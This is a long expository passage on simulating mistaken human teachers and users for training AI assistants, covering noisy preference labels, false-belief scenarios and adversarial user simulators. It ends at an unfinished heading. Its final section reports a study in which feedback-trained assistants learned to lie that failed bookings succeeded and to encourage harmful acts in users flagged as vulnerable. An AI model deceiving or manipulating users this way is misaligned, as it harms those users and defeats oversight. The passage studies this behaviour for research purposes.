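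Random flips distort the size of reward differences. If an otherwise perfect teacher's choices are flipped 10 percent of the time, the teacher chooses the better clip 90 percent of the time, however much better it is. A reward model that doesn't account for flips converts that 90 percent into a reward gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If A beats B and B beats C at that rate, the two gaps add up, so the model predicts that A will beat C about 99 percent of the time, but the teacher still chooses A only 90 percent of the time.

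Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. Half of all random answers are right, so this equals a flip rate of 5 percent. The assumption was reasonable, since *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) later measured mistake rates of 5 to 10 percent among its human annotators. In simulations, mistakes at those rates had little effect on performance in most games but seriously harmed it in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

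Flips also waste answers. If the teacher is otherwise perfect, each answer carries at most

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits of information, compared with one bit for a reliable answer. At a flip rate of 10 percent that is about 0.53 bits, and at 30 percent it is 0.12, so the agent needs at least eight times as many answers to learn the same amount. Random flips are mild only if the teacher has time to answer many more questions.

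### A mistake that repeats

If two clips have step rewards (5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4), the first is better because its total is 5 rather than 4. But a short-sighted teacher who halves the weight of each earlier step scores the first clip $5 \times \tfrac14 = 1.25$ and the second 4, and chooses the worse clip. The teacher gives the same answer every time. A reward model that fits these answers learns to value the behavior that earned 4 points above the behavior that earned 5, and more data only makes it more confident in that ranking.

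A bias does this kind of damage only if it is strong enough to change the order of the clips. With the milder weight of 0.9 in B-Pref, the first clip scores $5 \times 0.81 = 4.05$ and still wins. The same weight discounts early steps more in longer clips. In a 50-step clip, the first step counts for less than 1 percent as much as the last.

Cutting clips at random moments can also make a systematic mistake behave more like a random one. Suppose the 5-point event and the 4-point event are each equally likely to fall on any of the three steps. The teacher who halves the weights then prefers the 5-point event in six of the nine combinations, which is enough to rank the two events correctly in the long run. Random cutting can't help if one event always comes first. For example, someone who judges a whole conversation by its final message will always undervalue a good opening question.

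### What each error costs

Lee and colleagues tested their simulated teachers on two walking tasks and two robot arm tasks. The two teachers that give wrong answers, through random choices or flipped answers, often led to poor results. On the harder walking task, teachers that skip questions or declare ties produced better agents than a perfect teacher did.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for most of the same teachers. The table covers PEBBLE, a widely used method for learning from comparisons. The walking scores are out of 1,000, and the arm scores are success rates.

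| Teacher | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Ties | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipped queries | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| 10% flipped | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |
| 20% flipped | 490 | 171 | 22% | 20% |
| 30% flipped | 230 | 125 | 18% | 16% |

Each figure averages only five runs, and the runs varied widely, so small differences mean little. But flips were clearly more damaging than short-sightedness, which looks like the opposite of what we would expect from the clip example.

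One reason is that the two-legged walker learned from only 500 comparisons and the four-legged one from 2,000, so random errors had little chance to average out. The short-sighted teacher probably also got most pairs right, because Lee and colleagues chose tasks with frequent rewards, and a robot that walks well at the end of a clip has usually walked well throughout. The result might be quite different in a task where one early moment decides the outcome.

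More answers helped, but not always by much. At a 20 percent flip rate, doubling the number of comparisons raised the two-legged walker's score from 490 to 656, but raised the success rate for pressing a button only from 22 to 26 percent. One likely reason is that a neural network trained repeatedly on the same answers eventually memorises the wrong ones instead of averaging them out.

### Filtering out suspicious answers

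Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. Cheng and colleagues' own method, RIME, uses this tendency to look for wrong answers. RIME leaves a teacher's answer out of training if the partly trained reward model gives it a low probability, but reverses the answer and uses it if the probability is below one in 1,000. The cutoff for keeping an answer starts low and rises, ending at about 38 percent for the two-legged walker. Because an untrained reward model's probabilities would be unreliable, Cheng and colleagues first train it to reward unfamiliar situations.

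With 30 percent of answers flipped and twice the usual number of comparisons, RIME scored 741 on the two-legged walker, compared with 431 for PEBBLE. RIME pressed the button in 80 percent of attempts, compared with 22 percent for PEBBLE. The two methods did equally well on a running task, averaged over several flip rates.

RIME fails when the flip rate approaches one half. At 45 percent, its walker scored 164 after 1,000 comparisons and 313 after 10,000. With random answers, it scored 217 after 10,000 comparisons, so most of the 313 probably didn't depend on the teacher's preferences.

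Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 100 comparisons. The students disagreed with a reward written by experts almost 40 percent of the time, yet the robot, trained with RIME, learned to do several backflips in a row. If 40 percent of the answers had been flipped at random, the 100 answers would have carried about as much information as three reliable ones, so the students' errors were probably not random flips. The students may have erred mostly on pairs that were almost equally good, or they may have had a different idea of a good backflip.

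The second possibility makes it risky to filter out surprising answers, because an unusual preference can look just like an error. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead handles conflicting answers by training several reward models and combining them to suit each clip, so that one model doesn't have to average incompatible preferences.

### Errors that depend on the clip

Random flips are relatively easy to filter because they clash with the answers to similar pairs. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME on errors that depend on what the clips contain. It kept the share of wrong answers the same and changed only which pairs the teacher got wrong. These are RIME's scores when 30 percent of answers were wrong.

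| Pairs the teacher gets wrong | Two-legged walker | Runner | Four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips that differ in the force of the movements | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward model is least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips that the model is also unsure about | 369 | 295 | 156 |

All four kinds of patterned error were worse than random errors for the runner and the four-legged walker, but none was worse for the two-legged walker. RIME struggles to catch errors on pairs where the reward model is unsure, because the model makes no firm prediction that a wrong answer would contradict. Errors linked to forceful movements are sometimes easier to find, perhaps because they form a distinct pattern.

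When 10 percent of answers were wrong, RIME did worse with patterned errors than with random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons, covering eight kinds of patterned error on each of these three tasks. When 20 percent were wrong, it did worse in only 11. These counts are rough evidence, since each score averages five runs with a large spread. For one kind of error, the researchers also tried several settings at each error rate and reported one that they selected. On the running task, at least one of three methods with no filter beat RIME in 94 percent of cases.

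Knowing the kind of error helped a lot. When Li, Kethireddy and Das told the learner that the teacher confused similar clips, and how often, the learner could ignore the most similar pairs. It consistently beat ordinary RIME. A designer seldom knows this much about real people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) takes a related approach with robots. Its method identifies which features of a task the person's teaching left unclear, then asks the person to compare examples that would clarify them.

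Patterned errors can also be nearly harmless. In another test, a small vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, compared images of a cart balancing a pole. It got 46 percent of the comparisons wrong, but the agent trained on its judgments scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of judgments was flipped at random (higher is better). Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of images where the pole leaned at almost the same angle, so choosing the wrong one made little difference. A larger model got only 7 percent of comparisons wrong, but its agent scored −158, worse than the −22 with random flips. That comparison rests on a single run, so the difference may be due to chance.

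The share of wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they do. A simulator with the same overall error rate as real people could still train an assistant badly if it makes errors in different situations than they do.

### Noise added on purpose

Language-model researchers have also added errors deliberately. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated the paid annotators who compare a chatbot's answers, with errors added to reproduce over-optimisation, in which further training keeps raising the reward model's score while people start to like the answers less.

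This happened when Dubois and colleagues trained on human comparisons, but not when they used a single, very consistent GPT-4 annotator. That annotator agreed with the majority of human judges about as often as another person did (65 percent against 66), yet a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer than it could.

Dubois and colleagues then used 13 simulated annotators, built from three language models with different prompts, and flipped 25 percent of their answers. This produced over-optimisation, mostly because of the flips, since the same 13 annotators did not produce it without them. Flipping 25 percent of answers is equivalent to choosing half of them at random, whereas Christiano and colleagues had assumed that one in ten were random. The 25 percent rate was the lowest Dubois and colleagues tried that produced the effect, not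 an estimate of how often people err. It made the simulated annotators less consistent than real ones, with a single answer differing from the majority 43 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people.

The noisy annotators were good for comparing training methods, since the methods that did well with them also did well with human labels. They were bad for training a model to release. Human judges compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and preferred the new model's answers this often:

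| Source of the comparisons used in training | Share of answers people preferred |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated annotators | 43% |
| One consistent GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Training on the noisy comparisons produced no improvement that people noticed, which is a strong reason to keep random errors out of whatever supplies an assistant's reward. Mistakes in a simulated principal's requests don't cause the same problem, because the training program can still score the assistant against the principal's hidden goal.

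The annotators also had a consistent preference for longer answers. People chose the longer of two answers 62 percent of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64 percent of the time. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. If people choose longer answers because they look thorough rather than because they help, collecting more comparisons will make this bias worse.

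### From judging to asking

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) consider a wider range of human faults in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*. Their simulated user gives feedback on an agent's actions while the agent learns. They note that real advisers can be inaccurate or unavailable, and that they may also change their goals, favour praise or criticism, have preconceptions, know only part of the task, or respond so late that the agent applies their feedback to the wrong action. They suggest a way to simulate each fault. For instance, an adviser with partial knowledge would give feedback only in some situations, and a half-trained agent could play an adviser with preconceptions.

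Bignold and colleagues tested only accuracy and availability, using a problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Their 36 simulated users covered every combination of the two, each set from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20. A small amount of accurate advice helped a lot. Performance dropped most when accuracy fell to 40 percent, so that most of the advice was wrong. This fits the flip formula, where the order reverses once more than half of the answers are flipped. The researchers present simulated users as a cheap first test, not a replacement for people.

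Most of these simulated teachers start with the right answer and then add errors to it. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also starts with optimal advice, then lowers its accuracy, availability and knowledge. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) notes that human labels are less precise than its scripted ones, cover less of the data and contain errors, but it simulates only the errors. A filter can't recover the correct answer from someone with a false belief, because that person never had it.

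A principal also does much more than judge clips. Christiano and colleagues describe their own method as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. A principal makes requests, answers questions and reacts to what the assistant does, so one mistake can affect everything that follows. The programmer who asked for the needless reinstall, for example, may realise the mistake if the assistant shows which environment the script is using. A scripted teacher never revises its answers in this way, so an agent trained with one can learn to discount a doubtful answer but gets no practice in helping a person correct it.

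## Writing misstated goals, contradictions and false beliefs into a simulator

A principal's mistake can affect the whole conversation, so the designer has to plan it before the first message. The plan should include the cause of the mistake and what, if anything, would correct it.

The same programmer can make all three kinds of mistake. Suppose the programmer wants to get a script that produces a weekly sales report running again. The report must be a CSV file, and a shared package must stay at its current version because a colleague's program depends on it. The script stops with a ModuleNotFoundError because it is running in the wrong Python environment.

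### Leaving out part of the goal

For a misstated goal, the designer starts with the complete goal and damages it:

1. Write the hidden goal as separate requirements, each with a test. Here the script must run, the output must be a CSV file and the package version must not change.
2. Remove or alter one requirement. The programmer might forget to mention the colleague, or ask for an Excel file out of habit.
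3. Decide what would bring the missing detail back. The programmer might remember the colleague when the assistant asks who else uses the package, or might not remember at all.
4. Have a language model word the request from the damaged list.
5. Check that an assistant that follows the request literally would fail a test, and that a more careful one could pass.

The third step matters because people often never supply what they left out, like many of the patients in Bean and colleagues' sample.

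In the fourth step, the model that writes the message should not see the complete goal, or it may give the missing detail away. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) describes StressSim, a simulator with three components. One tracks progress towards the goal, another plans the next message, and the third writes the message from the plan alone. The plan has a field for any error the user should make, so readers of the log can tell which mistakes were deliberate.

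The designer should also include the same goals with complete requests, so that the assistant does not learn to question everyone.

### Basing a request on a false belief

A false belief needs more planning, because the simulated person has to keep acting on it while the world behaves differently. Ruan and colleagues specify four things for each case:

- the true state: the package is on the machine, but the script uses another environment
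- the observation: the programmer sees only the error message
- the belief: the package is missing
- the request: reinstall the package

The true state and the user's background come from existing data sets, and a language model writes the rest. The model is instructed to write an observation that fits both the truth and the false belief. The user must be firmly convinced of that belief, and the request must make sense if the belief is true but be useless or harmful in reality.

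The model then writes ten turns in which the user acts on the belief and sees what happens. One user, a home cook used to miso and curry paste, tries to make hot-pot broth by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water. Sesame paste is a dipping sauce and does not dissolve. In the ninth turn, the cook gets a smooth mixture in a small bowl and takes this as proof that the method works. In the tenth, the cook tries the whole pot again and fails.

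Another model scores each case on five criteria, including how realistic the user's actions are. Cases that score below 4 out of 5 go back for revision, and the researchers discard any that still fail after five rounds. The finished test set has 390 cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about education, 100 about software and 70 about culture. Human raters gave them about 4.3 out of 5 overall, with slightly lower marks for realism. The raters were AI specialists, who may not be good judges of how confused non-specialists behave.

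The filter probably makes the beliefs easier to infer than real ones, because one criterion is whether the user's actions point to a single belief, and real behaviour often fits several. The model is also instructed that the user should keep the belief when an attempt fails. That works for a fixed test, but in training the right evidence should sometimes change the person's mind. The programmer might ignore a statement that the package is already installed, yet accept a printout showing two environments with the package in only one.

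Adding a twin case in which the programmer's belief is true would make this kind of training safer. The programmer sees the same error and makes the same request, but the package really is missing. Because the messages are identical, the assistant can tell the two cases apart only by checking the machine. The designer can then set the proportion of each case to match how often such requests are wrong in recorded sessions.

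### How assistants handle false beliefs

Ruan and colleagues also studied real requests by having software engineers read 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a collection of users' conversations with coding agents. The instruction was complete and correct in 53 sessions, incomplete in 24, incorrect in 14, and both incomplete and incorrect in 9. The engineers traced 25 of the 47 flawed instructions to the user's limited view of the project and another 17 to preferences or earlier experience.

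Following the instruction literally would not have finished the job in any of the 47 cases. The agents recognised the problem and acted on it in only 9 (19.1 percent). In 22 cases, they did what the user asked. In the other 16, they asked a question based on the user's mistaken view of the problem, like an assistant that asks the programmer which version of the package to reinstall. Rewarding an assistant for asking questions would therefore not be enough.

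These figures come from sessions with more than eight turns. Long sessions probably have more problems than short ones, so 47 percent is likely too high for coding requests in general. The sample has only 47 flawed instructions, so the true share that agents handle well could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 33 percent.

The 390 test cases measure whether models propose better solutions when they think about the user first. In one condition, a model sees the observation and the request and proposes a solution. In the other, it first infers what the user believes and what kind of person they are, then uses both inferences in its solution. The table gives the percentage of checklist items that each model's solutions satisfied, averaged over the four subjects.

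| Model | Solution only | Belief and background first | The same, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Extra reasoning alone does not explain the gain. When GPT-5.6-Sol reasoned step by step without the instruction to consider the user's beliefs, it scored only 26.0. Giving models the correct belief generally improved their solutions, and giving them a belief and background from an unrelated case made the solutions worse on average.

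The instruction may partly work as a hint, though, because asking what the user believes suggests that the belief could be wrong. Every test case contains a false belief, so the test wouldn't penalize a model that treated every user as mistaken. The history helped much more than the instruction, probably because it shows the user's failed attempts.

Ruan and colleagues generated another 6,522 cases and used them to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, by reinforcement learning. The solution made up 40 percent of the reward, the inferred belief and background 25 percent each, and the format of the answer 10 percent. The model's average solution score rose from 11.1 to 15.1 without any history, and from 31.6 to 41.1 with ten turns of history. The training set contained no culture cases, but the model's score on them still rose by 9 points with ten turns, so it learned more than facts about the subjects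 in its training set.

In one test case, a developer thought a database tool was misreading the paths to some security certificates and asked the assistant to rewrite the paths. The untrained model agreed, but the trained model found that the certificate settings were never reaching the tool. Ruan and colleagues picked this example afterwards because the contrast was clear, so it is weak evidence of how the models typically compare.

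The training conversations were written in advance, so no simulated user replied to the model. The model learned to recognise false beliefs in a transcript, but it got no practice in asking useful questions or changing someone's mind. The simulated user has to take part in the conversation for the model to practise those skills.

### Scheduling a contradiction

To create a contradiction, the designer picks two conflicting statements and decides when the second one appears. For example, a simulated programmer might tell the assistant in the first message to leave all package versions alone, then ask it in the fourth to upgrade a shared package. The programmer's messages could be the same whatever the reason for the contradiction, so the training program needs a record of that reason.

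| Cause | Hidden goal | Reply when the assistant asks about the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Stays the same | The programmer meant to write "reinstall" |
| Change of mind | Changes at the fourth message | The colleague no longer needs the old version |
| Conflict of wishes | Includes both wishes from the start | The programmer wants a new feature and also wants the colleague's program to keep working |

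Without this record, a training program could penalise good behaviour. If it kept scoring against the original goal after the simulated person changed their mind, an assistant that followed the new instruction would lose reward. If it always scored against the latest message, the assistant would learn to act on slips. When wishes conflict, the designer has to decide how much each one matters, or which comes first. In this example, a separate environment with the newer package would satisfy both wishes, but an assistant that simply obeyed the fourth message would never look for that solution.

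Simulated people should sometimes change their minds, even though doing so is not a mistake. If every contradiction in training were a slip, the assistant would learn to hold people to the first thing they said.

A user can also seem to contradict themselves because the assistant misunderstood the first request. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) has separate labels for users who amend a task and users who correct an assistant's error. The amendment label could cover both users who change their minds and users who correct their own mistakes, so a simulator built to make mistakes would need to separate the two.

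### Prompting a model or training it on real users

A prompt gives the designer the most control, because it can specify what the programmer believes, which detail to leave out and when to contradict an earlier message. But models tend to overdo such instructions. *RealUserSim* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that hand-written directives produce exaggerated behaviour. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' prompt for a more realistic customer made one model express uncertainty too often.

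Prompted models also revert to being helpful. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), simulated users asked an assistant multiple-choice questions, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it offered an answer 61 percent of the time. A simulated programmer that did this might diagnose the environment problem for the assistant.

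They instead trained a model on what real users had written. They took 343,951 English conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise the user's general aim in each one. They then trained the model to predict the user's next message from the aim and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would leave. They started from a base model, which had no training as an assistant, because that worked better than retraining an assistant.

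The result, UserLM-8B, offered an answer to its own question only 6 percent of the time. It was also much better than GPT-4o at ending conversations when real users would. Naous and colleagues then used each simulator to present 65 maths and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6 percent when GPT-4o simulated the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8B did.

The lower score shows that UserLM-8B is harder to help, but not whether it is more realistic. It conveyed about 76 percent of the information in the task, compared with 85 percent for GPT-4o. It also added demands that were not in the task far more often (43.8 percent against 1.1 percent), such as a particular function name or a ban on certain built-in functions. People also leave out information and add demands, but no people attempted these tasks for comparison. In Zhou and colleagues' study, which included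 real customers, the agent did worse with fine-tuned simulators than with people.

A more basic limit of training on chat logs is that the model can learn how people word requests, but not how those requests differ from what they need. GPT-4o inferred each user's aim from the conversation, so if the user had misstated it and never noticed, its summary would contain the same error. A sensible approach is to write the mistake into the scenario and use a fine-tuned model for the wording.

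Newer models have not removed the trade-off. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that real users convey 56 percent of their task in the first message, while prompted models convey much more and then repeat themselves. Most fine-tuned simulators had the opposite problem, with 18.6 to 50.5 percent of their turns adding nothing about the task, compared with 6.9 percent for real users. The paper's own fine-tuned model, UserLM-2.0, came closest to the pace of real conversations and conveyed 90 percent of the task by the end.

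### Searching for difficult users

Designers can also look for behaviour that makes an assistant fail. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users with four hand-written kinds of difficult behaviour. They ask for unavailable services, digress, become impatient, or send incomplete messages. Asking for an unavailable service may come from a false belief about what the assistant can do, and an incomplete message may misstate the goal. Impatience and digressions make a conversation harder, but they are not mistakes about the task.

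StressSim searches for difficult behaviour automatically. For each task, a language model writes several sets of instructions for the component that plans the user's messages. The program tries them on the assistant, keeps the ones that cause the most trouble and has the model revise them, using up to 20 conversations per task. Each set of instructions gets the score

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j \;-\; 5\,(1-C),$$

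where $S_j$ is 1 if the assistant completes part $j$ of the task and 0 if it fails. $C$ is 1 if the user behaved fairly and 0 otherwise. A fair conversation scores between −1 and 0, and an unfair one scores −5 or less, so the search cannot win by cheating.

Sharma and colleagues compared StressSim with an ordinary simulated user and the four hand-written behaviours. They used two parts of τ-bench and MultiWOZ, a set of travel-booking tasks. The table shows the estimated chance that Gemini 3.8 Flash completes a task in all four attempts.

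| Simulated user | Travel booking | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 32% | 24% |
| Impatient or emotional | 84% | 39% | 20% |
| Fragmented messages | 92% | 14% | 20% |
| Digressions | 86% | 30% | 22% |
| Unavailable services | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| StressSim | 62% | 10% | 8% |

Requests for unavailable services did by far the most harm in travel booking, and fragments did the most harm of the four in the shop. An upset customer in the shop caused no more failures than an ordinary one. A simulated user's manner is evidently separate from how difficult it is to serve, so making it ruder would be a poor substitute for giving it a false belief.

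Some of the failures StressSim found look like ones real people could cause. In one, the user had booked a restaurant table for Sunday and then asked about a time after 16:45 on Monday. The user meant a train, but the assistant, GPT-5.4-nano, cancelled the table and rebooked it for Monday.

The search finds the worst case for a particular assistant and does not measure how often people behave that way. Instructions that StressSim developed against two smaller models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6-Sol in the shop, but those developed against GPT-5.6-Sol itself cut its success over four attempts from 30 to 11 percent. Training on these users could fix an assistant's weaknesses, but the designer would still need ordinary simulated people in realistic proportions.

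### Faults that look like human mistakes

A simulator can also make unplanned mistakes. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe persona drift, in which a model gradually stops behaving like the person it is meant to play or contradicts what it said earlier. They trained simulated patients, students and chat partners with a reward for consistency, which cut inconsistency by more than half.

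Drift can look like human error in a transcript. If a simulated programmer who knows little about Python suddenly explains how environments work, a reader might conclude that the programmer has learned something. In training, the difference affects the reward. When the programmer contradicts an earlier message as scheduled, the record shows which goal applies, but when the model loses track, the record contains no right answer and the assistant's score is arbitrary.

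Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* that the rate of such faults can depend on the assistant. Their simulated users had long instructions for booking a trip, which listed options to try in order and alternatives if those failed. A program decided in advance which bookings would succeed, so almost every departure from the instructions was the simulator's fault. The researchers ran one simulator, Qwen3 235B, on the same 500 workflows and changed only the wording of the assistant's replies.

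The simulator followed 62.8 percent of the workflows correctly when the assistant said only which task had succeeded or failed, and 92.8 percent when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. In one workflow, the simulator was supposed to ask for five car models in turn but stopped after three. When the assistant repeated each model's name, the simulator reached the fourth, which was available.

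People also lose their place in long lists, and repeating the details would probably help them too. But the designer did not give the simulator this weakness on purpose or measure it in people. An assistant trained with this simulator could earn extra reward by repeating everything, whether or not real users need it.

Teja and colleagues reduced the problem by having the simulator write notes before each message on which options it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. Average success across five reply styles rose from 80.0 to 93.5 percent, and the standard deviation between styles fell from 12.4 points to 2.0. The method needs a capable model, since it lowered the success of the smallest one they tested from 25.2 to 16.8 percent. The notes also have to include results. When the notes listed the options tried and remaining but not whether the last attempt had worked, the simulator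 often booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other cars.

A designer can estimate how often the simulator makes unplanned mistakes by switching off all the planned ones and counting the errors that remain. If their rate changes with the assistant's style, the simulator is not ready for training, because the assistant's style will change as it learns.

### Why evaluators forbid false statements

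Some designers want simulated users to make false statements only when the script calls for them. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grades simulated users on twelve rules in four groups, and breaking one rule fails the whole group. Simulated users fail if they invent a detail, mix up two orders, claim not to know something that the scenario includes, or agree when the agent suggests a wrong email address, all of which real customers do.

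An evaluator needs to know who caused a failure. If the simulated customer gives the wrong order number, the evaluator learns little about the agent from a failed return. A fault in the simulator can also make an agent look better than it is. With the five simulators compared with ARGUS, between 48.1 and 60.6 percent of successful conversations contained at least one violation by the simulated user, versus 33.6 percent with ARGUS.

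In one of these conversations, the user was supposed to ask for an expensive hotel and to consider price only if several expensive ones were available. The agent offered two hotels, and the simulated user immediately took the cheaper one. Both happened to be expensive, so the booking was correct and the agent passed, although it never had to handle the preference.

ARGUS keeps the user's remaining tasks in a list outside the language model. The list is an updated form of the agenda in older dialogue simulators. The model can add, remove or change a task only through fixed commands. In the shop tasks, this method raised the rule-following score of the largest model tested from 73.1 to 91.3 out of 100.

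Zheng and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for following the rules at every step, and it scored 85.8. But it was worse at getting through all of the user's tasks than a version trained by imitation (74.9 against 80.1). They suspect it learned to end conversations early to avoid further penalties. A designer who trains a simulator to make realistic mistakes should watch for the same effect, because a simulated user that ends the conversation early has fewer chances to make unrealistic mistakes.

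The ban on falsehoods allows a simulated user to state a false belief if it is written into the scenario, because the judge compares the user's statements with the scenario. A customer may say that they don't know the order number if the scenario says they don't. By the same logic, the programmer may say that the package is missing if the scenario includes that belief, but would fail if they made the claim up.

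Evaluators and designers of fallible principals can therefore agree about mistakes that are written into a scenario. They are more likely to disagree about fine-tuned simulators, which learn their mistakes from chat logs rather than taking them from a scenario. For example, the demands that UserLM-8B adds to a task could count as inventions under the ARGUS rules, even if a real user might make them.

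### Checking that a planned mistake is fair

StressSim's definition of fair behaviour is a useful starting point. The simulated user must state or confirm any information the assistant needs before the assistant supplies it. Without this rule, the search could make any assistant fail by having the user withhold a necessary detail, such as an order number. The user must also keep pursuing the assigned goal, sound natural, remain consistent, let the task progress and avoid excessive repetition.

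In the shop tasks, between 90 and 100 percent of StressSim's conversations met these conditions on the first attempt, compared with between 46 and 96 percent for the hand-written behaviours. A language model judges whether the conditions are met, and Sharma and colleagues checked it against two people on 100 conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its overall verdicts scored 0.68 with one person and 0.84 with the other. It agreed with them least about whether the user had conveyed all the information, mostly because it was too strict.

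A simulator with planned mistakes needs looser versions of three of these conditions:

- **All information conveyed.** Some real patients never mention a symptom, so this rule would exclude them. It is enough that the assistant could find the information, either by asking or by using a tool. The programmer never mentions the active environment, but the assistant can look it up.
- **Consistency.** The StressSim judge rejects any user who contradicts an earlier constraint. The designer can exempt a scheduled contradiction and still reject all others.
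- **A fixed goal.** After a scheduled change of mind, the judge should use the new goal.

Finally, the simulated person should respond realistically when the assistant does badly. *ConvApparel* (2026) tests this with conversations in which people shopped for clothes with either a good recommender or a deliberately poor one. A simulator fitted to conversations with the good recommender should react to the poor one as people did. All the simulators differed noticeably from people, but those built from data adapted more realistically than one that relied on a prompt.

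An assistant in training often performs poorly, and its behavior keeps changing. A simulated programmer should lose patience with an assistant that reinstalls the package three times, and evidence should persuade the programmer more easily than insistence does. If insistence works just as well, training gives the assistant no incentive to offer evidence.

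## Choosing the reward and deciding when the assistant should defer

When the simulated programmer asks for a reinstall, the training program can score the assistant by asking the programmer for a rating or by running the script to check whether the result meets the hidden goal. The two scores mostly agree if the programmer never errs, but they can differ if the programmer has a false belief, because a reinstall may please the programmer and still leave the script broken.

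Rewarding an assistant for approval encourages it to exploit the principal's mistakes. If it is instead rewarded for reaching the principal's hidden goal, it benefits from working out that goal despite the mistakes, but it may also learn to ignore what people tell it.

### Approval as the reward

Approval is easy to collect because the simulated user is already there. Naous and colleagues used it to train their assistant, but they evaluated the finished assistant with a separate checklist.

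Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when simulated users are easy to manipulate. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated three steps. First, the model talked to simulated users, and a language model rated its replies as those users might. Next, a program picked out the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Finally, training made replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely.

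| Situation | Weakness of the simulated user | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Likes support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip or a table | Cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim that the booking succeeded |
| Advice about a risky choice | Enjoys the choice at first and rates later replies higher | To leave out the dangers |
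| Political questions | Likes agreement | To endorse the user's views, however extreme |

The starting model did almost none of this, apart from some bad advice about risky choices. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme.

In the booking conversations, the assistant itself creates the user's false belief. In one, a user wanted a restaurant table for an anniversary. The reservation system returned an error, but the assistant said it had booked the table. The user could not see the error, so they had good reason to approve.

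Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant could read notes about each user's past, with clues to their character. It learned to encourage harmful behavior in the vulnerable 2 percent and behaved properly with everyone else. In one pair of test conversations, a man described shouting at his staff and his wife. The assistant offered to help him find the causes of his stress when the notes suggested he was independent, but told him that his staff and family were weak when the notes suggested he was gullible.

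A sensible majority of users doesn't protect the vulnerable minority if the assistant can tell the two groups apart. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement gains $g$ points with a vulnerable user and loses $l$ points with anyone else. An assistant that treats everyone alike gains reward overall only if $0.02g > 0.98l$, so the gain has to be more than 49 times the loss. An assistant that can distinguish the groups gets the gain without the loss, however small the vulnerable group is.

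Neither of the two remedies tested worked reliably. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training helped in some situations. In the booking task, though, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of booking. For example, after the booking tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the assistant dwelt on how tiring subtitles can be.

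Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. On a test of whether models change their answers to please the user, where lower is better, the starting model scored 0.14 and the one trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored 0.13. A therapy model trained with added safety data was still harmful with the users it had trained on, even though it scored 0.06.

The users were all simulated, and the researchers wrote the weaknesses into their prompts, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often real users reward bad behaviour. But they show that an assistant can learn to find and exploit a weakness through ordinary training, which is the relevant finding for anyone planning to build weaknesses into a simulator. Training an assistant to look only a message or two ahead doesn't prevent this, since most of these assistants were trained that way.

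### The hidden goal as the reward

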